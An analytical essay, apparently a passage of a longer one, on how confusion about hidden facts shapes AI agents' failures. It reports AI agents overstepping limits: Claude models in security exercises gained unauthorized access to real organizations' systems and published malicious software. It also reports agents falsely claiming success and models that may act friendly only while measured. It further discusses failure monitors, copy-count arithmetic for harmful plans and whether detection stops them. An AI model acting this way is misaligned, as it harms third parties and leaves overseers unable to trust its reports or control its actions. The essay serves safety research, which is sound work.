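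A reader of their essay mentioned research suggesting that trained networks already contain reliable features they don't use, and that retraining only the last layer is enough to make the networks use them. If that holds for causal confusion, a small amount of training could let a model use abilities it had acquired long before.

The results so far don't show such a leap. The padlock model hardly improved, and the tic-tac-toe model made most of its gains in the first of two retrainings. But the card game shows how a leap could happen. In the ten-card version, the model set to "won" wins 50.2% of its games. Four rounds of retraining raise that to 53%, and someone watching the score might conclude that retraining doesn't work. Eight more rounds raise it to 97%. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, but this has little effect on the score until those odds are near even. With more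 cards, the score stays nearly flat for more rounds, but the climb takes about as many as before.

### Agents trained by imitation and then by reward

Wagenmaker and colleagues note that developers now routinely follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in robotics as well as language. Current agents have therefore had much of the interaction that must be absent for the optimists' argument to hold.

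The Remote Labor Index tests such agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the earlier figure was not a lasting limit on agents that start out as imitators.

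This rise doesn't show that removing confounding was the cause. The agents of 2025 had been trained with reinforcement learning too, so the comparison isn't between pure imitators and agents that learned by acting. A better test would measure a single model's self-delusion before and after reinforcement learning and check whether its competence improved as the delusion decreased. Douglas and colleagues did roughly that with their padlock, and competence barely changed. They named full-scale language models as an obvious next step.

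## Whether the failures are erratic or can be foreseen

Critics often call a confused agent's failures unpredictable. That could mean that it fails differently each time it meets the same situation, that nobody can say in advance where it will fail, or that its failures have no consistent direction. The car that relies on its brake light and the player that guesses between two boxes differ in all three respects. The entries in the table are inferred from how the two examples work, not measured.

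| | Car that relies on its brake light | Player that guesses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same situation produce the same failure? | Yes. With the light off, it never starts to brake. | No. With the prize always in box 1, it still opens box 2 half the time. |
| Can someone who knows the confounder foresee the failure? | Yes, almost to the frame. | Only that about half the rounds will fail, not which ones. |
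| Do the failures push in one direction? | Yes, toward not braking. | Not in the choice of box, but it always expects a prize. |

If you know the confounder, you can foresee a good deal about both agents. For example, if you know that the expert heard where the prize was and the clone didn't, you can work out that the clone will be wrong half the time but always certain. If you don't know the confounder, testing either clone on new recordings won't help you foresee its failures, because the same misleading patterns hold there. The worse agent can even score higher on such tests, as happened with the driving model that predicted better but drove worse.

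Running the agent repeatedly exposes some of these failures but not others. If the box player faces the same round ten times, its choices will vary, and a tester will see that it is guessing. But the robot arm that ignores a late change of instruction would pass a thousand repeats of any test in which the instruction stays the same.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Researchers can measure how far failures repeat by running a model many times on the same task. Score each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the fraction of attempts that succeed. The average squared distance from a perfect score is then 1 − p, and it splits into two parts:

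- Squared bias, (1 − p)², is how far the model's average score falls short of 1.
- Variance, p(1 − p), is how much single attempts scatter around that average.

The two parts add up to (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p. The variance share is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So on a single pass-or-fail task, the variance share equals the success rate. It is 0 for the car when it should start to brake, and ½ for the box player.

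For a set of tasks, researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

The variance share is the chance that a model would succeed if it retried a task chosen at random from its failures. Suppose two models both succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails the same tenth of the tasks, its share is 0, and you could predict every failure from a list of those tasks. If the other has a 10% chance of failing each task, its share is 0.9, and no list of tasks would let you predict when it fails.

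The two examples show that a low share is not a reliable sign of a dangerous agent with a fixed wrong goal, nor is a high share a reliable sign of a confused but harmless one.

The car has a share of 0 because it can't do something it needs to do, not because it has a wrong goal. The robot arm fetched the newly requested bowl in only 2 of 80 trials after a late change, a share of 0.025, but it usually carried out the wrong task skillfully. The measure doesn't distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that uses its abilities for the wrong end.

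The share also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the box player always opens box 1 instead of choosing at random. It has no more information than before, and if the prize is in each box equally often, it still loses half its rounds. But it now loses exactly when the prize is in box 2, so its share drops from ½ to 0. Developers can make a similar change to a language model by having it always give its most probable answer.

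The clone's share of successes also depends on what counts as success. In the version of the game where a player can look inside a box first, the clone never looks, so its share is ½ if success means finding the prize and 0 if success means looking first.

Finally, the share doesn't measure how often an agent fails or how much harm a failure does. An agent that succeeds at every task 99% of the time has a share of 0.99, whether its failures are misspelled words or deleted databases.

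### How the failures of language models divide

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the variance share to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They treat bias as a sign of the first kind of failure and variance as a sign of the second.

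They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

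For software, they scored every unit test separately as a pass or a fail and used the split described above. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure works with probabilities. If y is the correct answer, f is the model's probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is an average of those probabilities over all attempts (a geometric one), then

average error = D_KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of D_KL(f̄ ‖ f)

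The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Repeating the analysis with squared differences between probabilities gave similar results. Unlike pass-or-fail scoring, these measures count variation among wrong answers. For example, a model that picks at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question never succeeds, so variance's share of its error is 0 under pass-or-fail scoring, but 1/3 with squared differences.

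In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that the variance share rose with length for every model and every kind of task. It also rose with the number of actions in the software tasks. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers then split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer half had a much higher variance share but about the same accuracy.

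Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Gemma 3 models showed a similar split, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

Some methods make the errors less erratic. Allowing models more reasoning slightly lowered the share of error due to variance for all of them except Sonnet 4, though this effect was much smaller than that of a model happening to reason for longer. Averaging E attempts by o4-mini divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. As Hägele and colleagues note, an agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making another.

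The study did not vary what the models' training data left out, so its results can't show whether confounding by a hidden cause makes failures more or less erratic. The closest experiment used small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models then acted on their own predictions. This is behavior cloning, but each of the program's steps depends only on its current position, which the clone can see. Larger clones got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their errors. Even a clone with nothing hidden from it can therefore fail erratically on a long task.

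### What critics of the study say

*The Hot Mess of AI* first called the variance share "incoherence", and its conference abstract states that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, "the more incoherent they become". An online essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conflates the word's technical meaning with its everyday one. In the essay's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever errs, yet it is extremely incoherent by the technical definition because nearly all its error is variance. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

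In the discussion under the essay, one of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Its abstract now says that the models' failures, rather than the models themselves, become more incoherent with longer reasoning, but it still calls larger models more incoherent in several settings. The same author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

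Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, apologized for a hastily written blog post about it but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein thought the model in the essay's example would be much better to face, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a lasting plan, but it doesn't address the fear of a single bad action, such as the clone's choice of box when the frog is ten times as bad as the prize is good.

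The essay also criticizes the paper for selective emphasis in its results on model size. Larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that variance makes up a larger share of error as intelligence grows in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But one of those two is the experiment with small clones, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The evidence from actual language models is mixed, and Sohl-Dickstein concludes only that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

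Even a clear rise in the variance share with model size is hard to interpret, because improvement alone can raise the share. If a smaller model never solves a problem and a larger one solves it half the time, the variance share under pass-or-fail scoring goes from 0 to ½.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on harder tasks, and this result was not guaranteed. One reader of the essay thought it was trivial as well, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. This objection is weaker, because a model that lacks an ability makes the same mistake every time, and that counts as bias. On a single pass-or-fail task, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 20% lowers variance's share of the error from 0.8 to 0.2.

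The rise doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers, even though comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. Critics have pointed out that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. That would be a property of the question rather than the model. A model may also sometimes become unsure partway through an attempt, which would both lengthen its reasoning and scatter its answers, making uncertainty a confounder in the study.

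Another complaint is that the variance share combines failures that have different causes and need different repairs. An agent on a long task may lose track of a warning it read at the start. It may never look for a fact it could have learned by asking, which is Gao's silent guessing. Or it may have every relevant fact in view and still weigh them badly. One proposed test repeats the warning just before the decision, then gives the agent an explicit way to ask for information, to see which failures each change removes. This would be useful here because confounded imitation predicts the kind of failures that asking would fix. The agents in Liu and colleagues' tests that saw a warning sign and went ahead anyway would need a different explanation.

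The two sides also disagree about deception. The essay criticizes the paper for assuming that a model won't hide its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. But the essay's side points out in the discussion that the model could look friendly while anyone is measuring it, and then the bias would be missing from the data.

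In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call their results a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of unintended goals. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They have good evidence that, for tasks with definite right answers, failures are less repeatable on long tasks than on short ones. Applying this finding to superintelligent systems requires extending the trend a long way.

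### Recent agents across repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 general assistant tasks. The other was τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and a wrong answer key can make a reliably correct agent look like one that reliably fails.

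Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The car would score 1 and the box player 0. Every model scored low, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the outcome, and some models were much more sensitive to this than others.

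Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to attempt a task. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, much less than accuracy did.

An erratic agent would be easier to work with if its stated confidence predicted its failures. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, was noticeably better in recent models. Recent models had also improved at giving successes higher confidence than failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

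After practice on its own rounds, the box player gives every round a 50% chance of a prize and finds one half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is the same in every round, users can't tell from it which rounds the player will lose. Better calibration can therefore help users estimate how often an agent will fail without helping them predict when.

Confidence stated in advance can also mislead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the overconfidence shrank across successive Claude models.

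Agents also report success after they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of customer service agents from eight model families. In settings where only the agent could act on the system, 45–48% of failures ended with the agent claiming to have done the job. In a telecom setting where the customer could act too, the figure was 3%. Other language models were poor at spotting these false claims because they relied on how confident the closing message sounded. Simple statistical detectors trained on the text did considerably better.

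The box player is certain of a prize, so it would make the same false claim if it had to report before opening the lid. But Advani's agents could often have checked the result, and the data don't show that imitation taught them not to check.

### Which task will fail, and which run

Forecasting an agent's failures can mean predicting which tasks will be hard for it, or which of several attempts at the same task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that researchers had often measured task difficulty when they hoped to predict which attempts would fail.

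The usual score for a failure predictor is AUROC, the chance that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 10% and every run of the second a risk of 90% scores 0.9 without using any information about individual runs. Within either task, it predicts which attempts will fail no better than chance.

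The same thing happens on a large scale. In the collections of runs examined, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind an AUROC score were between different tasks or different models. On one collection, a predictor that knew only how often each model had failed each task scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task.

People and models can foresee quite well where agents will struggle. In one benchmark's set of 134 tasks, which its designers had sorted into three levels of difficulty, agents failed 31% of the easiest, 71% of the middle group and 96% of the hardest. A predictor that used only the level and the subject area scored 0.826. Such forecasts are useful. In a replay of recorded runs with a fixed computing budget, agents solved 162 tasks when tasks were chosen by their likely success and the computing they would need, and 53 when tasks were taken in turn.

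Predicting which attempt will fail is much harder. Within a task, monitors that watched the first few steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that a monitor would need to score about 0.84 to 0.93, and higher on some tasks, for stopping runs early to save enough effort to be worthwhile. They also looked inside two open models for signs of trouble that the models' behavior didn't show, and found almost none early in a run. Signals grew stronger later, and for one group of models the score rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten.

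*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple probe of a model's internal activity can predict its success before it has written anything. That doesn't conflict with these results, because a model's attempts at a given question are identical until it starts writing. Such a probe can therefore estimate how often the model will succeed, but not which attempts will.

Across 17 models, failing runs tended to be harder to tell from successful ones in more capable models (the score for telling them apart had a correlation of −0.66 with capability). That score was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, no better than chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues don't claim that capability causes this, since the models also differ in other ways.

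They also didn't test whether missing information was the cause. But the same pattern would appear if an agent guessed a hidden fact and then acted like someone who knew it. The box player walks up to a box the same way whether it holds the prize or the frog, so a monitor that sees only the player's behavior can't do better than chance at telling bad choices from good ones. But a monitor that knows where the prize is could stop every bad choice before the lid comes off.

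## What the confusion implies for risk

An AI agent can do serious harm through a sustained plan, such as seizing a power grid and holding on to it, or through a confident accident, such as sending $5 million to the wrong account because it treated a guess as fact. Confusion about hidden facts makes the agent guess wrong more often. This makes harmful plans less likely to succeed, because their steps build on one another and a single wrong guess can ruin them, but it also makes accidents more common.

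### A plan that depends on five hidden facts

In an example with invented numbers, a harmful plan depends on five yes-or-no facts. The people in the training records knew all five, but the records leave them out, so the agent guesses each one and acts on its guess. It gets all five right with probability

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about 3% of the time. That is good protection against one agent that tries once. But if 100 copies each try once and guess independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

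1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Longer plans are less likely to succeed by luck. With ten hidden facts, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is only about 9%, and raising it back to 96% takes more than 3,000 copies. The number of copies needed doubles with each extra hidden fact and halves with each one the agent can find out.

The copies also have to guess differently, because 100 attempts with the same guesses are no better than one. Sohl-Dickstein argues that an erratic model's goals would vary between copies, which is reassuring if a plan needs many copies to work together. But if it needs only one copy to guess right, a high variance share is worse for everyone else.

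Now suppose the copies try one after another, and people sometimes notice a failed attempt and stop the rest. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, d the chance that people notice a failure, and r = (1 − s)(1 − d) the chance that an attempt fails unnoticed. The chance of a success within 100 attempts is

s·(1 − r¹⁰⁰) / (1 − r)

| Chance that people notice a failure and stop the rest | Chance that the plan ever succeeds |
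|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

So the protection depends on how many attempts are possible and whether anyone notices the failures. If all 100 copies try at the same moment, anyone who notices a failure will be too late to stop the other attempts.

A self-deluded agent might not try again by itself, because it expects its first guesses to be right, as the padlock model does. But if people start a fresh copy every morning, each copy makes a new attempt. An agent that remembers its failures needs at most 32 attempts, or at most six if each failure reveals one wrong guess.

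### What the same guesses do to ordinary work

When 100 copies attempt the plan, about 97 of them fail, and each of those has acted confidently on at least one wrong guess. Most agents spend their time on ordinary tasks, where a wrong guess is the thing to fear. Let g be the chance that an agent guesses everything right in a task, q the share of tasks that are harmful plans, C the harm from a plan that succeeds, and A the harm from an ordinary task that goes wrong. The expected harm per task is then

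q·g·C + (1 − q)·(1 − g)·A

Confusion lowers g, which reduces the total only if q·C is greater than (1 − q)·A. If one task in a million is a harmful plan, confusion helps only if a successful plan does about a million times as much harm as an ordinary accident. Someone who fears human extinction can easily accept that this condition holds, but someone who thinks imitators will almost never attempt such a plan should want them less confused.

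The formula leaves out the harm from failed plans. It also assumes that people give a confused agent as much work as a competent one, when they might stop using it. But Kirk and Krueger did not expect such flaws to keep models out of use. They pointed to adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, which remained an unsolved problem but seemed unlikely to prevent deployment.

### Competence or alignment

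Besides making an agent worse at what it attempts, confusion could change what it attempts. Kirk and Krueger saw causal confusion as more of a threat to alignment than to competence. They distinguished understanding human concepts from reasoning with them, and thought the reasoning was more likely to fail. On this view, a system might know what people mean by "permission" and still not use the idea when deciding what to do. It would still be able to carry out harmful plans, but would lack a consideration that might have kept it from pursuing them.

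Roman Leventov disagreed in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on their essay. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, and "x-risk" means existential risk.) Leventov called causal confusion "much more about capabilities than about alignment", at least for the long-term risk from superintelligent AI. No part of a complex system knows the full effects of its actions, so any intelligence will make mistakes in new situations, as people did when they put lead in petrol. A superintelligent AI might be confused about something vital to people, such as human consciousness, which it probably wouldn't experience itself. Leventov thought this risk wasn't negligible, but was minor compared with the other reasons such a system might kill everyone.

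Robert Kirk replied that the essay was about whether training on fixed data could produce a superintelligence at all, since a superintelligence would hardly be confused. Kirk added that confusion is a matter of degree and scaled-up training on fixed data plausibly leaves a model confused about much of how the world works.

That reply supports Leventov's conclusion about superintelligence more than it weakens it, because if a superintelligent system isn't confused, confusion won't be what makes it dangerous. The important disagreement is about less capable systems, but Leventov set aside short- and medium-term risk and made no strong claim about them. If confusion comes in degrees, a system can be competent enough to do great damage while still confused about something people care about.

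They also disagreed about how long the confusion would last. Leventov thought a neural network could infer a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he couldn't observe. Kirk answered that a model with only fixed data could guess at such a cause but never confirm it, and that Mendel could intervene.

Another reader asked for an example of a hidden factor that would make a model unsafe, not just worse at its job. The reader's own examples were the web address a text came from and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for, and neither seemed dangerous. A program that runs out of memory is a nuisance, and a list of such cases would support Leventov. But records also often omit whether someone had permission to do what the record shows them doing, and a wrong guess about that is more serious.

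Kirk and Krueger were not sure that ordinary AI research would fix confusion, even if it is mainly a capability problem. They thought many powerful abilities might not require a proper understanding of causes, and that developers might pursue those abilities first. The confusion that remained would then be the kind that doesn't hurt performance, so nobody would have a commercial reason to remove it.

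### Keeping a model confused on purpose

Douglas and colleagues suggested that developers might use the handicap as a safeguard. Larger models do better on almost every task, including some that people could misuse. Developers could choose training data that leads a model to imitate powerful agents that are "mistaken about their causal position", meaning wrong about what they can influence or which long sequences of actions they could complete. The proposal is a form of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

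Part of the limit's appeal is that bigger models don't outgrow it, as the card game showed. It is also tightest for long plans, which people fear most, and developers could impose it without listing forbidden goals. But it would hamper useful long projects just as much, so a company selling agents for such projects would have to give up the ability it was selling.

Further training on the model's own outputs could undo the handicap, as Douglas and colleagues showed in the same paper. A developer who wanted to preserve it would have to forgo much of the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If the developer published the model's weights, anyone else could do that training. Users could also weaken the handicap without any training, since the plan's chance of success doubles with each of the five facts they type into the prompt.

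Checking that a model is still confused would be difficult too. The delusion measure requires the true probabilities, which are known for a padlock game but not for the world. The incoherence measure didn't track skill even in tic-tac-toe. Over two rounds of retraining, it rose from 4.48 to 4.625 for the model that moved first, while that model got clearly better at the game. An inspector relying on the measure would have concluded that the handicap was intact. Poor performance wouldn't be proof of confusion either, because competence can rise suddenly after several rounds with little visible change.

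The proposal would also cause accidents, because an agent that is wrong about what it can influence will sometimes affect things it believes it can't. Something like this happened in 2026, though nobody intended it.

### Agents that misjudged where they were

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to find a secret hidden on a fictional target's machine. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each and did not have the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to released models.

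In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the evidence came from real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

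Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When researchers replayed one decision with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an outright statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

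It isn't clear that the model's stated belief was genuine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the behavior mainly to a false belief that the models had formed "arguably reasonably". By September, the company had concluded that it should not have inferred so much from what the models wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Examining the model's internal activity gave weak hints that its confidence was overstated. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

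Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that a company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's site and the name matched its fictional target's. It engaged with the site in about 69% of replays, which fell to 23% with a notice that access was forbidden and to zero with a direct note from the operator. This resembles causal misidentification. In a sealed exercise, the systems an agent can reach are usually the ones it may attack, but being reachable is not what makes them permissible targets.

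Nothing shows that confounded imitation caused any of these incidents. The models had been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The company suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. Mythos 5 also had the relevant evidence, while a confounded imitator typically goes wrong because it lacks a fact.

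The incidents show that an agent can be wrong about its situation and still be good at long tasks. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and worked around one obstacle after another. Whether its surroundings were real did not affect whether its next step would work, and it made that point about routine steps in five places in its reasoning. In the invented example, an agent that knows all five facts its plan depends on is no less competent for being wrong about a sixth that only determines who gets hurt.

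Cohen and Hutter argued that a pure predictor would have no reason to seize outside resources if it believed its choices affected nothing outside the computer. But an agent instructed to break into something has one less reason to hold back if it believes the same thing. Trouble can also occur when the internet connection is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after it had deliberately been given internet access.

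The incidents also give some idea of how many attempts are possible and how easily they go unnoticed. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, all from one company's tests. The affected organizations had not detected the activity, which began as early as April. The review missed the fourth incident, which took place in January and came to light in August.

### Testing before and after interactive training

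A safety test of a pure imitator is a poor guide to the same model after it has learned from its own actions. Before such training, testers should look mainly for confident accidents by breaking up the correlations in the records. They can switch the brake light on by hand, change the robot's instruction halfway through, or hide a fact and give the agent a way to ask for it. After the training, they need to repeat those tests and check whether the model can now complete long plans that it used to fail at. Testing at several points during training is safer than testing once at the end, because the change might be abrupt.

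The results can move in either direction. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on twelve scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. The model averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 late in it. The kind of interaction also mattered. The finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more tasks that teach appropriate limits averaged 2.8. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting that. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference, but it now considers the decision a mistake.

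A single good outcome is weak evidence. One of the four models, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, and Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging in July. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In an Anthropic exercise resembling the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had stated that the surroundings were fake, and they were right. The exercise therefore can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a fake one, a limitation that is hard to remove from simulated tests.

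A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. It is safer to give the monitor facts that don't come from the agent, such as a list of the systems the agent is allowed to access.

Developers also have to decide where interactive training should happen. Kirk and Krueger thought training a general system in the open world looked dangerous, because its actions could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to correct it. Sealed simulations avoid that danger, but if Anthropic's suggestion is right, a model trained in them may learn to act as if nothing it affects is real.

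### Where pure imitators are used

The optimists' case applies best to robots and driving programs that have learned only from recordings. They are unlikely to carry out long harmful plans that nobody demonstrated, so precautions should focus on accidents. How much confusion is tolerable depends on the job. A driving program that misjudges ice can kill someone, while a fruit-picking robot that misjudges ripeness wastes a piece of fruit.

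Scale matters for accidents as it does for plans. Suppose a robot makes one harmful guess in every 10,000 tasks, a rate few people would notice in a trial. A fleet of 1,000 robots doing 100 tasks a day each would have about ten accidents a day. If the robots all rely on the same misleading cue, those accidents could all happen on the first day the cue fails.

Developers can often remove the need to guess instead of trying to improve the guesses. They can give the driving program the weather forecast that the human drivers heard, or require a check before any action that can't be undone. If a rule had made the clone look inside the box first, it would have avoided every frog.

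Developers also have to make sure that a pure imitator stays one. Kirk and Krueger had the impression that companies commonly retrain models on data that earlier versions influenced while in use. Once a robot is retrained on its own attempts and their results, it is learning on-policy, and a safety argument that relied on its confusion no longer holds.
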